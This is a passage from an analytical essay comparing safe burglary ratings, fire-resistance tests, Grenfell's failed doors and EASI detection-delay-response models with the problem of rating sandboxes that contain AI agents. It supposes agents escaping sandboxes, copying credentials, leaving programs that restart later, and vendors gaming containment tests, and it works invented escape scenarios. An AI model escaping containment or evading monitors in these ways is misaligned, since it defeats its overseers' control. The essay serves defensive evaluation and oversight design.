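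A barrier tested with old tools may not resist newer ones. For example, a wall that was good enough in 1954 may not be good enough against a modern diamond drill. Standards bodies respond by adding tools, as CEN did with its T2 test in 2019, and by changing the classes. Security Safe Store lists several classes that UL has discontinued, including TR-30 and TR-60 for torches alone, X-60 for explosives alone, and TX-60 for torches and explosives. In the current range, every class that includes torches or explosives also includes ordinary tools. UL may have made this change because a burglar who can bring a torch can also bring a drill, so a safe tested only against the torch would look stronger than it was.

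Discontinuing a class doesn't remove the labels from safes that people already own. Security Safe Store's table still lists the old labels beside the current ones, so a buyer of a second-hand safe could easily mistake a decades-old result for a recent one. A sandbox rating could avoid this fairly easily, because its publisher could give it an expiry date and withdraw it online as soon as somebody finds a better attack.

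New knowledge can shorten a safe's resistance as much as new tools can, and it is harder to track. In 1983, thieves opened the vault door of a Lloyds Bank safe deposit at Holborn Circus, close to Hatton Garden. According to *Hatton Gardens programme*, the method never became public. At least two customers sued the bank and two companies belonging to the lockmaker Chubb, for £460,000 and £125,000. If the method was new, owners of similar doors could not have known that theirs might now resist for much less time.

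### Working time and real time

Most real burglaries take longer than a test of the same barrier would. In the Hatton Garden burglary, roughly 54 hours passed between the alarm call and the gang's departure early on Sunday. The gang got through the wall on the first night but couldn't push over the heavy cabinets behind it, so they left at about eight in the morning. On Saturday, two of them went to buy a replacement part, and the gang returned that night to finish. A test clock would have stopped during the break, so a rating in net working time would have greatly understated how long the owners had to discover the hole.

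The same gang also had advantages that a safe's test time doesn't account for. Its leaders had planned for months and made at least one dry run to the area. They seem to have had keys to the outer doors, door codes and security PINs. A burglar targeting a mass-produced safe can prepare further by buying the same model and practising on it at home.

Practice shortens an attack, but not necessarily to less than the safe's rated time. UL's testers also prepare before the clock starts, so a rating already assumes a well-prepared attacker. Burglars are more likely to open a safe sooner than its rating when they prepare for longer than the testers did and find something the testers missed.

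Blaze describes a defence that makes practice less useful. Many safes contain relockers, devices that jam the bolts if they detect signs of an attack. In a mass-produced safe, a burglar can predict where they are and avoid them. Makers of some high-end safes place them at random, so practising on one safe doesn't reveal the layout of the next. Even an expert then has to use a slower, more cautious method, which also makes the minimum time needed to open the safe easier to predict. Such variation could matter more for software, because an attacker can easily make exact copies of many sandboxes and practise on them all day.

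### What Blaze wants computer security to learn

Despite these failures, Blaze thinks people in computer security should envy safe ratings. His 2004 paper, *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, argues that safe designers define the attacker's abilities and resources more precisely than computer security did. They can also combine their measurements, for example by using how long a safe resists attack to work out how quickly someone must respond to its alarm. Blaze wrote that information security had nothing close to these metrics.

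Blaze (2005) says in *The second sincerest form of flattery* that mechanical locks and alarm systems often fail much more gradually and predictably than computers do. An attack on a safe usually takes time and carries some risk of exposure, while an attack on a computer can be cheap, safe for the attacker and easy to repeat elsewhere.

Part of Blaze's explanation is that safe locks are designed to work with parts that don't quite fit, since no factory can make perfect ones. He complains that software security has instead tried to eliminate every bug that might matter. He suggests that programmers accept that some bugs will remain and build systems that stay secure despite them. A sandbox applies this idea to the agent inside it, since its builders assume that the agent may misbehave. But the sandbox's own code may not tolerate bugs, and many sandboxes depend on a single kernel having no serious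 flaw.

Safe technology changes slowly, while computer security has a rapid cycle of new attacks and defences, without "the luxury of generations of hindsight". This weakens the case for copying safe ratings, as Blaze partly acknowledges.

Safes have become more like computers since 2004. Blaze warned in the paper that electronic locks depend on sound software as well as sound mechanics, and that it wasn't clear how to measure their security at all. The SecuRam flaws support his warning. They took few resources to exploit and were easy to repeat, which is how he had described failures in computers.

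### The locksmiths' objection

Many locksmiths thought Blaze should not have published his paper on safes. He had already angered some of them with a paper on locks that share a master key. After the technology site Slashdot linked to his draft on safes, about 50,000 people downloaded it in a weekend. Locksmiths sent him angry emails, and some wrote to his department chair, dean, provost and head of campus security at the University of Pennsylvania. A few of those who wrote raised copyright concerns about the paper's photographs, which Blaze had taken himself.

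Boing Boing's *Locksmiths freak out over "Safecracking for the computer scientist"* (2005) quotes a locksmith who accused people like Blaze of abusing a position of trust by "publishing trade secrets in the name of research". The angry locksmiths argued that open discussion helps criminals more than owners. Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, reported another view common in the trade, that customers are not the best judges of the threats they face. On this view, a customer who reads about an exotic attack may buy an expensive lock he doesn't need.

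The objection has some force. A burglar can use a published method the same day, but a software update can't fix a mechanical lock, and replacing the lock on every affected safe could take years. Still, the objection applied poorly to Blaze's paper. He replied that nothing in it would let a reader quickly open a safe of decent quality, and that it was favourable to safes, concluding that they largely do what their users need, especially as part of a larger security system.

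Opinion didn't divide strictly by profession. In *'Safe cracking' article and matt Blaze*, a thread on a locksmithing forum, a customer wrote that he would be outraged if professionals were keeping such information from him. Schneier (2005), in *Safecracking*, acknowledged that secrecy was open to reasonable debate but sided with Blaze. A locksmith commented under the post that the trade overreacts "constantly".

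Secrecy also fails to keep knowledge from capable attackers. In *Safecracking at the NSA*, Blaze recounts discovering that a classified journal of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, had published an analysis of mechanical safe lock combinations more than ten years before his paper. The analysis suggested a practical shortcut, new to him, for guessing them. So at least one government knew that some locks were weaker than they looked, while most owners did not. Omo and Rowley told SecuRam about both techniques in spring 2024 but kept them secret until 2025 because the company threatened legal action, and people went on relying on the locks in the meantime.

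Much of the dispute is about attack methods, which a rating doesn't need to include. GSA can take a lock off its approved list without explaining how to open it. A testing body for AI sandboxes could likewise publish the attacker, the budget and the revised time, and give the details of the attack only to whoever has to fix the flaw. Owners would still have to trust the testing body, but they would know that the old rating no longer held.

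### Which of these faults could a better test fix?

Better tests could prevent several of these failures. Testers can attack every side, as they already do for UL's X6 classes. They can rate the lock, walls and door as one product, based on whichever part fails first. They can also ask who holds override codes and try to obtain one by deception. GSA's testers already get the source code of a lock's software. With the same access and enough time, UL's testers would have had a good chance of finding what Omo and Rowley found in their spare time. A rating could also state the preparation time and total elapsed time alongside the net working time, so that readers could see how much of the attack the net time leaves out.

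Regular retesting corrects ratings that were based on outdated tools, but only after somebody has discovered the new tool or method. Between the discovery and the retest, the rating is too high and its users don't know it. Every timed rating has this fault, because no team can time an attack it hasn't thought of.

The fault matters more for electronic locks than for steel doors. A better drill might cut a steel door's resistance from thirty minutes to twenty, which still leaves time for an alarm and a quick response. A newly discovered flaw in an electronic lock can cut the resistance of every lock of that type to seconds at once. Software sandboxes are much more like the lock. A longer search for flaws before the rating is published would make such a sudden loss of resistance less likely, but a rating in hours can't show the chance that remains.

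## How are fire ratings tested, and why do they mislead?

Builders have used timed fire ratings for more than a century, and people have long misread them. A wall with a two-hour rating has held back a controlled fire in a furnace for two hours. In a building it might last much longer or fail sooner, and the rating doesn't indicate which.

### The furnace test

Testers build a sample wall, floor or door into the opening of a furnace and adjust the burners so that the temperature follows a set curve. The American standards for this test are ASTM E119 and the very similar UL 263, and the international one is ISO 834. The current edition of ISO 834, *Fire-resistance tests* (2025), still classifies building elements by how long they meet certain criteria under standard heating curves.

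FSETools' *ISO 834 Standard Fire*, a page of documentation for engineering software, gives the curve as:

**T = 20 + 345 log₁₀(8t + 1)**

T is the average furnace temperature in degrees Celsius and t is the time in minutes. At 60 minutes, 8t + 1 is 481, whose logarithm is about 2.682. Multiplying by 345 gives 925, and adding the starting temperature of 20 gives 945 °C.

Most of the rise comes early. The furnace reaches 576 °C after five minutes and 842 °C after thirty. After that, each doubling of the time adds only about 104 °C, so a two-hour test ends at 1,049 °C. The temperature in the formula never falls, although a real fire eventually runs out of fuel and cools.

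SteelConstruction.info's *Fire testing* lists three ways a sample can fail. It fails on load if it collapses or can no longer support the weight on it. It fails on integrity if flames or hot gases get through. Testers check for this by holding a cotton pad near any gap to see if it catches fire, trying to push a gauge through the gap, and watching for sustained flaming. It fails on insulation if the temperature of the far side rises by more than 140 °C on average or more than 180 °C at any one point.

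The American limit for a wall is nearly the same, a rise of 250 °F on the side away from the fire. In an example from the National Insulation Association's *Hourly Fire Ratings*, the laboratory is at 75 °F, so the test stops when that side reaches 325 °F. This limit seems to come from early experiments on when blocks of wood would catch fire in a small tube furnace. After the fire, the testers also spray the wall with a high-pressure hose.

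Some elements have to meet all three criteria, and others only one or two. A glass screen and a brick wall could therefore both have sixty-minute ratings, even though a person could stand next to the wall during a fire but not next to the screen.

### Fire tests for record safes

Document safes have their own test, UL 72, which limits how hot the inside of the safe can get. UL's *Tests for Fire Resistance of Record Protection Equipment* (2026) has three classes, each named after its temperature limit in degrees Fahrenheit. The humidity limits below come from a guide by the safe maker Gunnebo (2015).

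| Class | Highest temperature inside | Highest humidity inside | Records it should protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 350 °F (177 °C) | 100% | Paper |
| 150 | 150 °F (66 °C) | 85% | Magnetic tape, photographs |
| 125 | 125 °F (52 °C) | 80% | Flexible computer disks |

A safe can pass a two-hour Class 350 test even if its interior gets hot enough to ruin any tape inside. UL relies on temperature and humidity limits and doesn't test with tapes or disks in the safe, because checking what every kind of record can survive is outside the standard's scope.

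After the testers turn off the burners, they leave the safe in the closed furnace and keep recording the temperature inside the safe. Its thick walls have been absorbing heat for an hour or two, and some of that heat keeps moving inwards, so the contents may be hottest some time after the rated period ends. Gunnebo says the inside must not exceed the limits at any time, so a safe that is still cool after two hours can fail later. Testers who took the safe out and opened it at two hours would miss this later heating, which could damage the contents of a safe lying in hot rubble after a real fire.

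Every record safe also has to pass an explosion test. The testers expose it suddenly to high temperatures, because steam or other gases can build up inside faster than they escape and burst it. In an optional impact test, the safe falls 30 feet, roughly what might happen if a burning building's floors gave way, and must protect its contents from heat before and after the fall. Gunnebo says that a "Fire Endurance" label means the safe has passed only the endurance and explosion tests, while "Fire and Impact" means it has passed all three. The difference matters in a fourth-floor office, because a safe labeled only "Fire Endurance" has not been shown to survive a fall.

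A fire rating doesn't measure how well a safe resists burglary. UL excludes the burglary resistance of a record safe's lock from the standard. The US National Park Service, in advice on storing records, says that containers built to resist fire rarely withstand a forced attack for more than a minute or so, so a safe that resists fire for two hours could resist a forced attack for only one minute.

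Nor is it safe to assume that a product sold for fire protection would pass the test. When the DoD Lock Program hired a laboratory to test ten commercial containers for computer media against the Class 125 limits, it found that two met them. (A data sheet from the DoD Lock Program, apparently about the same tests, gives the number as three.)

### Where the standard fire came from

The heating curve for building elements is a convention that a few committees settled on early in the twentieth century. *The Historical Basis of Fire Resistance Testing*, a two-part 1978 history by Babrauskas and Williamson, traces controlled tests of walls back to Germany in 1891. In London, Edwin Sachs led the British Fire Prevention Committee, which formed after a warehouse fire in 1897 and tested building products in gas-fired furnaces.

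At an international congress in 1903, Sachs proposed that the trade stop using the word "fireproof", which he said dishonest sellers used to pass off unsafe products, and say "fire-resisting" instead (Law and Bisby, 2020, *The Rise and Rise of Fire Resistance*). He also proposed three classes of protection: temporary (at least 45 minutes), partial (90 minutes) and full (two and a half hours). Vendors who say that nothing escapes from their sandboxes are making roughly the kind of absolute claim that Sachs wanted to replace with timed ratings.

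Ira Woolson, an American delegate, took the idea home. His committee replaced the three names with one-hour, two-hour and four-hour protection and proposed a standard heating curve. In 1915 he described the work to colleagues as "feeling our way in an entirely unknown field", and two years later he warned that a curve would be "pretty hard to change" once adopted. The curve in ASTM E119 today is still essentially the one from 1917, and Britain adopted it in 1932 after considering alternatives.

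Woolson and Sachs meant the furnace test to be harsh, and their design was a reasonable guess by the standards of the time. The ratings became misleading when people treated minutes in the furnace as minutes in a real building.

### Why two hours in the furnace is not two hours in a building

ASTM's *E 119-00* (2000), an earlier edition of the American standard, warns that the test exposure is "not representative of all fire conditions". Real fires depend on the amount, type and location of the fuel, the ventilation, the size and shape of the room, and how much heat the walls absorb. Researchers have measured higher gas temperatures in real rooms than in the test furnace. How fast a fire heats up also affects some kinds of structure much more than others.

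In the 1920s, Simon Ingberg of the US National Bureau of Standards tried to relate furnace tests to real fires. He filled rooms with real contents, burned them and recorded the temperature. He proposed that a real fire was as severe as a furnace test if the areas under their temperature curves were equal. This let him estimate how many minutes a structure would have to last in the furnace to survive a fire with a given weight of fuel per square foot.

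Ingberg called this an approximation, and it is a rough one. Ignoring a few refinements in his method, a hypothetical fire that burns at 1,100 °C for 20 minutes has the same area under its temperature curve as one that burns at 550 °C for 40 minutes, because 1,100 × 20 and 550 × 40 both equal 22,000. But radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. The fires burn at 1,373 and 823 kelvin, so the hotter one radiates (1,373 ÷ 823)⁴, or about 7.7, times as strongly. Even in half the time, it gives off almost four times as much radiant heat. Law and Bisby quote a textbook's statement that there is "no theoretical justification" for the equal-area rule. Engineers have since devised many other ways of converting real fires into furnace minutes, but Margaret Law, who reviewed the formulas in 1997, suggested that the converted time was not a useful quantity for design.

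Law and Bisby accept the criticism that test furnaces are variable and poorly controlled, so a door that lasts 31 minutes in one laboratory might last 28 in another. European laboratories introduced a different type of thermometer to make their furnaces more alike, but the American standard didn't adopt it.

Testers also heat only one wall, beam or floor at a time. In a building, a hot beam expands and pushes on its neighbours, and when it sags they may take over its load or come down with it. The furnace can't reproduce this. Law and Bisby attribute the collapse of three buildings at the World Trade Center in 2001 to interactions between elements. Such interactions can also help, as in a fire at Broadgate, a London office development, where the structure carried its loads by routes that the test doesn't consider.

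Their third example is an underground car park in Gretzenbach, Switzerland, whose roof failed and killed people because of how the structure behaved as it cooled after a fire. The test for record safes includes cooling in the furnace, which can reveal this kind of danger, but the standard test for building elements has no cooling phase.

Several of the best-known fire researchers have wanted to get rid of the test or change it drastically. Tibor Harmathy and T. T. Lie wrote in 1970 that standard fire resistance did not measure how an element would perform in an actual fire, and was not even a perfect way to compare elements. The Japanese researcher Kunio Kawagoe said his ambition was to abolish the test. Bisby writes in *Structural fire safety when responding to the climate emergency* that structural engineers, by and large, "don't actually know" what level of safety the present framework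 provides.

### Where the required minutes come from

The number of minutes that building rules require is even less scientific than the number measured in the furnace. In Britain, a government committee drew on Ingberg's work in 1946 and decided that offices and flats, which have relatively little to burn, needed one hour of fire resistance. An hour was supposed to be enough for the structure to survive if everything in the room burned and nobody put the fire out. The committee noted that the figure was an average and that some fires would be worse.

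It also introduced a thirty-minute period with a different purpose, which was to give people time to escape and, with luck, to let the fire brigade get to work before anything fell down. Nobody expected a thirty-minute building to survive a fire that burned itself out. Thirty minutes and sixty minutes look like two points on one scale, but the first is meant to delay collapse until help comes and the second to outlast the fire. Law and Bisby reasonably call this confusing.

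Later changes owed a good deal to negotiation. England's 120-minute requirement for buildings over 30 metres, introduced in 1992, was apparently a compromise between a national advisory committee and London's surveyors, who already had a stricter local rule. Ian Smith, writing about the proposals in the *Architects' Journal* in 1990, pointed out that a fire is no more severe in a tall building, so the extra minutes were a safety margin. He also noted that the proposals did not indicate how much safety was required. Some of the heights at which the requirement goes up have odder origins, such as a 50-foot threshold in the 1952 rules that seems to come from the reach of a wheeled ladder.

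Law and Bisby conclude that the required periods of fire resistance are a "knowing approximation". In 2001, Scotland stopped giving the requirements in minutes and began describing them as short, medium or long. The official responsible said that "we must get away from numbers" because people took them as a forecast of how long a building would last.

### The case for keeping the ratings

The ratings still have some value, and Law and Bisby, who criticise them at length, also give the best defence of them. The furnace is so hot that anything that lasts a long time in it has qualities that would help in a real fire. Other things being equal, an element that lasts longer in the furnace will very probably do better in a building fire, provided it doesn't add fuel to the fire. A buyer can therefore safely choose a sixty-minute door over a thirty-minute one without assuming that either would last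 its rated time in a real fire.

The ranking isn't completely reliable, because the speed of heating affects structures differently. A structure that outlasts another in the furnace could do worse in a fire that starts slowly and burns longer. The ranking is more reliable for two similar steel beams than for a steel frame and a timber one.

Experience also supports the ratings. Engineers have a hundred years of test results and have learned a lot about protecting structures from severe heat. Fires have rarely brought down buildings designed this way, but that is partly because severe fires are rare, so the record is weaker evidence than it seems. Law and Bisby think that the system has been good enough for most buildings and most fires, but that it doesn't define an unusual building, so designers have to work out for themselves when to stop trusting it. Couchman, writing from within the steel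 industry in *What is fire resistance*, similarly concludes that the concept is established and easy to use but that engineers should be open to alternatives.

### Grenfell Tower and the doors that lasted fifteen minutes

The defence assumes that the product installed in the building is the same as the one tested in the furnace. At Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London where a fire killed 72 people in June 2017, the installed products often differed from those tested.

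A company called Manse Masterdor replaced 104 flat entrance doors in Grenfell Tower in 2011 and 2012. Official guidance called for doors that could hold back fire for thirty minutes from either side and had passed a smoke-leakage test. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* examined two certificates for this type of door. Both confirmed thirty minutes of fire resistance, but the laboratories had tested only one side, and the inquiry found no evidence of any smoke test. According to guidance published by the Local Government Association, the British standard permits one-sided testing in some circumstances, but glass-reinforced plastic doors like these should be tested from both sides.

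The doors on the flats also differed from the doors in the tests. Barbara Lane, a fire engineer who gave expert evidence, examined many of them after the fire and found numerous discrepancies in how they were built. Her report, *Flat entrance and stair fire doors* (Lane, 2018), quotes government guidance that small differences in details such as glazing, seals and frames "may significantly affect the rating". The inquiry accepted her evidence and concluded that many, if not all, of the replacement doors fell short of the guidance for this reason too.

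Nobody at the organisation that managed the tower compared the doors with the certificates. A fire risk assessor who advised the organisation attended the installation of a trial door and told the inquiry that he had checked the sticker and seen smoke seals on the frame. On that basis he was satisfied with the rating.

After the fire, the police sent one of the flat doors for a furnace test, and it failed after 15 minutes. *GRP composite fire doors test results* (2019), from the British housing ministry (MHCLG), reports that the ministry then tested 20 different Manse Masterdor doors, and that its expert panel concluded people couldn't rely on them to meet the standard. The ministry next tested 22 doors from eight other manufacturers, in 11 tests that covered both sides. Two of these tests, on doors from Birtley Group and Britdoors, ended in failure in under 15 minutes. Both firms blamed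 a production flaw in how they had set the letterbox in that batch.

The failures had no common pattern, with some doors giving way at the glass, some at the letterbox and some at the frame. The ministry also found signs that manufacturers had relied too much on written assessments, in which an expert judges how a door would perform with different fittings, or with the fire on its other side, without a furnace test of that version. According to the trade magazine Inside Housing, nine of 12 popular composite door models failed the government's tests, and tens of thousands of doors needed replacing.

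Timber doors did far better. MHCLG put 25 different ones through the same test, and every one lasted thirty minutes on both sides. So the test was not too hard to pass, and thirty-minute ratings for timber doors seem to have been accurate.

A fire door has to be closed to hold back a fire. About 77 of the tower's roughly 120 self-closing devices were missing or broken after the fire. Some had come with screws that were too short. Others were so strong that elderly residents struggled to open their doors, and the managers' repair staff often responded to complaints by removing the device. The same risk assessor reported no missing closers after an inspection in October 2016. About a week later, a fire brigade officer checked a sample of doors and found three that were defective. The inquiry thought the assessor probably didn't routinely look at the inside of the doors.

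The inquiry held that the lack of working closers was an important reason why many residents couldn't escape while the stairs were still fairly clear, because open doors let smoke into the lobbies. It also found that conditions that night were so bad that even a fully compliant door would have given little protection. These findings are consistent if having the doors shut early mattered more than how long they could resist flames later. If so, the closer, a cheap part that the rating depends on but the label doesn't list, mattered more than the number of minutes the door was rated for.

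### Manufacturers who gamed the tests

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry also examined how the companies Arconic, Kingspan and Celotex had tested and sold cladding panels and insulation. Most of the tests measured how readily materials burn and spread flame, and they didn't produce a rating in minutes, but the companies' conduct would corrupt a timed test just as easily.

Celotex wanted to sell its insulation for tall buildings, which meant passing a large-scale test on a mock-up of an external wall. In 2014, it placed fire-resisting boards at critical points in the mock-up to make sure it passed, then obtained a test report that didn't mention them. Kingspan relied for years on one test from 2005 to sell its insulation, though the wall tested was unlike those most customers were building. Later tests with a newer version of the product went disastrously, but the company kept selling it. Arconic's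 cladding panels could be fixed in two ways, and the company withheld poor test results for the one used at Grenfell. The inquiry described all this as systematic dishonesty and found the laboratory that ran Celotex's test complicit in it.

Laboratories that rely on manufacturers for business have a reason to be lenient. Manufacturers can also choose which results to publish, so a customer who sees a pass can't tell whether the product failed earlier tests.

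### Fire does not look for the weakest point

A fire heats whatever is near it. A badly fitted letterbox may well fail before the rest of the door, but only if the fire happens to be near that door. A burglar searches for weak points, as the Hatton Garden gang did when they drilled through the vault's wall instead of attacking its formidable door.

A furnace test can be physically wrong and still be useful because real fires, though they differ from the standard curve, don't change in response to it. Fires didn't burn any hotter because Woolson's committee published its curve in 1917. But an attacker who learns how a laboratory tested a barrier can attack it in a different way.

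Ranking is the best argument for fire ratings, but it is a much weaker argument for rating AI sandboxes. A high score in one severe fire test usually goes with decent performance in another, because both depend on similar qualities, such as thickness and insulation. A sandbox's resistance to one line of attack may have nothing to do with its resistance to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sandbox would hold for 40 hours against an agent attacking the kernel but only one hour against an agent trying to steal a credential, while a second would hold for ten hours against either. A laboratory that tested only kernel attacks would rank the first sandbox well above the second, but an agent free to choose its attack would escape the first in one hour and the second in ten.

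Past experience is also a weaker guide to AI containment than to fire safety. Fires obey the same physics as they did in 1903, even if furniture has changed, so engineers can still learn from old ones. But a sandbox's two-year record against past models is little evidence that it will hold against next year's. A burglar could also deliberately exploit a shared flaw, such as the one in the SecuRam locks, whereas if ten thousand doors have the same faulty letterbox, only the few that happen to be near a fire will fail in any year.

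### Which faults would carry over?

Testing parts separately would do more harm in a sandbox rating than in a fire rating. A bad joint between a wall and a floor matters in a fire only if the fire happens to burn there, but an intelligent attacker will try the connections between a sandbox's parts early, because designers most often make mistakes there. A laboratory that times the virtual machine, the network filter and the credential system separately can't assume that the whole sandbox will last even as long as its weakest part.

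The gap between the sample and the product would carry over to AI containment too. Copies of a program are identical, unlike two plastic doors, but operators change settings. If a strict network filter keeps breaking the agent's work, an operator may loosen it, much as the repair staff took the closers off the doors. The rating would then apply only to the sandbox as it was tested in the laboratory.

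Sandbox vendors would have the same incentive to game tests as manufacturers of fire-rated products. A vendor could submit a specially hardened version, choose a weak model as the attacker, or pay for several tests and publish only the best result. A sandbox test would therefore have two intelligent opponents, the vendor and the agent, whereas a fire test has only the manufacturer.

Just as furnaces vary, an AI agent may take a different route each time it attempts the same task. This variation is easier to deal with in a sandbox than in a fire laboratory. A furnace test ruins the door, so few manufacturers will pay for twenty tests, but testers can restore a sandbox from a saved copy and run the attack again.

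Testers of record safes keep measuring the temperature after the burners go off, because the contents can still be damaged while the safe cools. Sandbox testers would also need to keep watching after an agent is stopped. If an operator stops an agent after five hours, the sandbox may seem to have held, but the agent could already have copied a password that works elsewhere or left behind a program that starts the next day. A test that ended when the agent was stopped would count this as a success.

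AI containment ratings could repeat the British confusion between thirty and sixty minutes. A fire ends when it runs out of fuel, and an agent with a fixed token budget stops when it runs out of tokens. One operator might want a sandbox that holds until then without anyone stepping in. Another might want only enough time for a person to wake up and shut the agent down. Both would state their needs in hours, but the first could no longer rely on the rating once someone gave the agent a bigger budget or restarted it.

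## How much delay is enough once detection and response are counted?

An operator who wants just enough delay for a person to shut an agent down can easily misjudge how much is needed, because an hour of delay usually helps much more after the alarm than before it.

### Schwartau's rule

Winn Schwartau, an American writer on computer security, expressed the comparison as a rule that he calls time-based security:

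**P > D + R**

P is how long the protective barrier holds, D is how long detection takes, and R is the time from the alarm until somebody has dealt with the problem. If P is greater than D + R, the defenders stop the attack before it succeeds.

In an article for *Cyber Defense Magazine*, Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery shop. One hammer blow breaks the window, so P is 0. The alarm goes off within a second, and the robbers allow themselves two minutes before the police arrive. With no protection, the shop's exposure time is D + R, or 121 seconds, and the owner has to ask how much a robber can steal in that time.

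Schwartau sets P to 0 for computer networks too, because nobody knows how long their defences would hold against a new attack. In his network example, software detects the attack in ten seconds and somebody gets the message two minutes later. That person takes five minutes to reach a place where they can act and two more to fix the problem, so the exposure time is 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He admits he allows five minutes so as not to embarrass his audiences. He says notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

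The subtitle of Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998) advertised "provable security models and formulas". He is more modest in the magazine article, where he writes that the rule is no panacea but gives security a common unit that organisations can measure and compare. He advises them to measure detection and reaction first, then choose their barriers. In *Times Higher Education* in 2000, he called protection "unmeasurable". A trustworthy rating in hours would provide the measurement he thought was impossible.

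The rule is little more than arithmetic, so calling it "provable" doesn't mean much. The hard part is finding the right numbers, especially for D, because an alarm might go off in ten seconds or never.

### The critical detection point

Since the 1970s, security planners at nuclear sites have had a fuller method, which replaces the single detection time with a chance of detection at each stage of an attack. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, a calculation simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. Bennett worked at Sandia, a US government laboratory that has taught versions of the method ever since.

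Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) explains the calculation in an appendix, *EASI Model*. Garcia treats detection, delay and response as one system, in which a planner judges each part by its contribution to the whole. Purvis (2013), in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, summarises her view that deterrence has little value for securing an asset, and that a system needs a high enough chance of detection and a long enough delay.

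To use the method, a planner lists the steps of an attack in order, with the time each step takes and each sensor's chance of detecting the attacker. The planner then works backwards from the attacker's goal, adding up the step times to find how much time is left at each sensor. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), the notes for a training course, the critical detection point is the last sensor that leaves more time than the response needs.

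The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one sensor detects the attack in time. If the critical detection point is sensor k, then:

**P(I) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)**

Here p₁ is the first sensor's chance of detecting the attack, and so on. Suppose that an AI agent needs three steps to escape from a sandbox and copy a valuable file, and that there is a sensor at the start of each step. (All the numbers are invented.)

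| Step | Duration | Chance of detection at its start | Time left at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 0.3 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 4 hours | 0.5 | 5 hours |
| 3 | 1 hour | 0.8 | 1 hour |

If the response takes three hours, the first two sensors are early enough and the third, the best of them, is too late. The chance of interruption is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the agent gets the file 35% of the time. An operator who compared only the seven hours of total resistance with the three-hour response would wrongly think the file was safe.

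The operator could try to improve on this in several ways:

| Change | Sensors that are early enough | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | First and second | 0.65 |
| Cut the response to 45 minutes | All three | 0.93 |
| Lengthen the last step to 4 hours | All three | 0.93 |
| Double the first step to 4 hours | First and second | 0.65 |
| Move each sensor to the end of its step | First only | 0.30 |

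Doubling the length of the first step makes the whole attack two hours longer but gives the defenders no more time to respond. Suppose the second sensor raises the alarm. In Schwartau's rule, P is then 7 hours and D + R is 5, so the defenders have a margin of two hours. Doubling the first step increases P to 9, but it also increases D from 2 to 4, so the margin is still two hours. The third sensor still goes off an hour before the end. According to Sandia National Laboratories, delay without prior detection "is not meaningful", except possibly as a deterrent.

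The last row of the table has the same barriers and sensors as the first, but the alarms come later. *Intrusion Detection Misconception* explains that a layer of a building's security adds useful delay only if the intruder is detected before breaching it. Likewise, if a sandbox alarm goes off when the agent has already reached the host machine, the hours the agent spent getting there don't count toward the operator's time to respond.

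A short extra delay can greatly improve security if it is added in the right place. In an example from the Sandia course, a saboteur takes a little over five minutes to break through a fence, two doors and a wall and destroy a pump. Guards who respond in 120 seconds have a 0.64 chance of interrupting the attack. The course raises this to 0.9973 by combining three improvements, including 30 seconds of extra delay at the pump. Adding 30 seconds at the fence would not improve the chance, but adding them at the pump would raise it to 0.89 without the other two improvements, because the alarm at the wall would then give the guards enough time to respond.

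Extra sensors can be as useless as extra delay. In an exercise in Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011) about an attack on a reactor building, cutting the guards' response time from 146 seconds to 90 raises the chance of interrupting the attack from 0.54 to 0.88. Then adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 0.99, and adding a vibration sensor to a fence after that leaves it at 0.99.

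### When the times vary

So far every step and every response has taken a fixed time. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, treat both as random. Their formula has no sharp cut-off and gives each sensor partial credit:

**P(I) = A₁R₁ + (1 − A₁)A₂R₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)A₃R₃ + …**

A₁ is the chance that the first sensor detects the attack and the alarm reaches the responders. R₁ is the chance that they then arrive in time. Each later term covers the case in which all earlier sensors failed to raise an alarm.

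To find R for a sensor, Bennett and Sasser assume that the time left and the response time are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves). Then:

**R = Φ((mean time left − mean response time) ÷ √(variance of time left + variance of response time))**

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the safety margin into a probability. In the three-step example, suppose the last step takes 60 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 20, and the response takes 45 minutes with a standard deviation of 15. The average margin is 15 minutes, and its standard deviation is √(400 + 225) = 25 minutes. Φ(15 ÷ 25) is about 0.73, so the responders are too late more than a quarter of the time when only the third sensor goes off. The overall chance of interruption is 0.3 + 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.73, or about 0.85, compared with 0.93 when the times were fixed.

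An excellent sensor can be nearly worthless if it detects an intruder a few seconds too late. In one of Bennett and Sasser's examples, a saboteur passes a camera with a 0.3 chance of spotting him, then a door sensor with a 0.97 chance. The guards take four minutes on average to arrive, but he needs only 3.6 minutes to finish after reaching the door sensor. The chance that they interrupt him is 0.35. Improving the camera's detection chance to 0.8 raises the chance of interruption to 0.75. Halving the response time instead raises it to 0.91, because the door sensor then detects him early enough.

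A sharp cut-off between sensors that count and sensors that don't can make the estimated chance of interrupting an attacker too high or too low. In an example from Snell (2014), of Sandia, the third of five sensors leaves about as much time as the response needs, so it gets a 0.5 chance of a timely response. With Snell's figures, counting that sensor fully gives a chance of interruption of about 0.85, and ignoring it gives about 0.4. Weighting each sensor by its chance of being early enough gives 0.62.

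Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2026), in *Stochastic, multi-path vulnerability assessment of a physical protection system*, criticise EASI for assuming a fixed critical detection point. This criticism applies more to the simplified version in the 2007 course than to the 1978 formula. But they also varied detection probabilities and communication reliability in 100,000 simulations, and found a wider spread of results than fixed points would give. *Adversary path analysis of a physical protection design using a stochastic approach* also objects that EASI gives no measure of uncertainty with its answer.

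The same complaint can fairly be made about the three-step example. If the second sensor's chance of detection could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the answer could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.79, instead of exactly 0.65.

### Averages hide the slow responses

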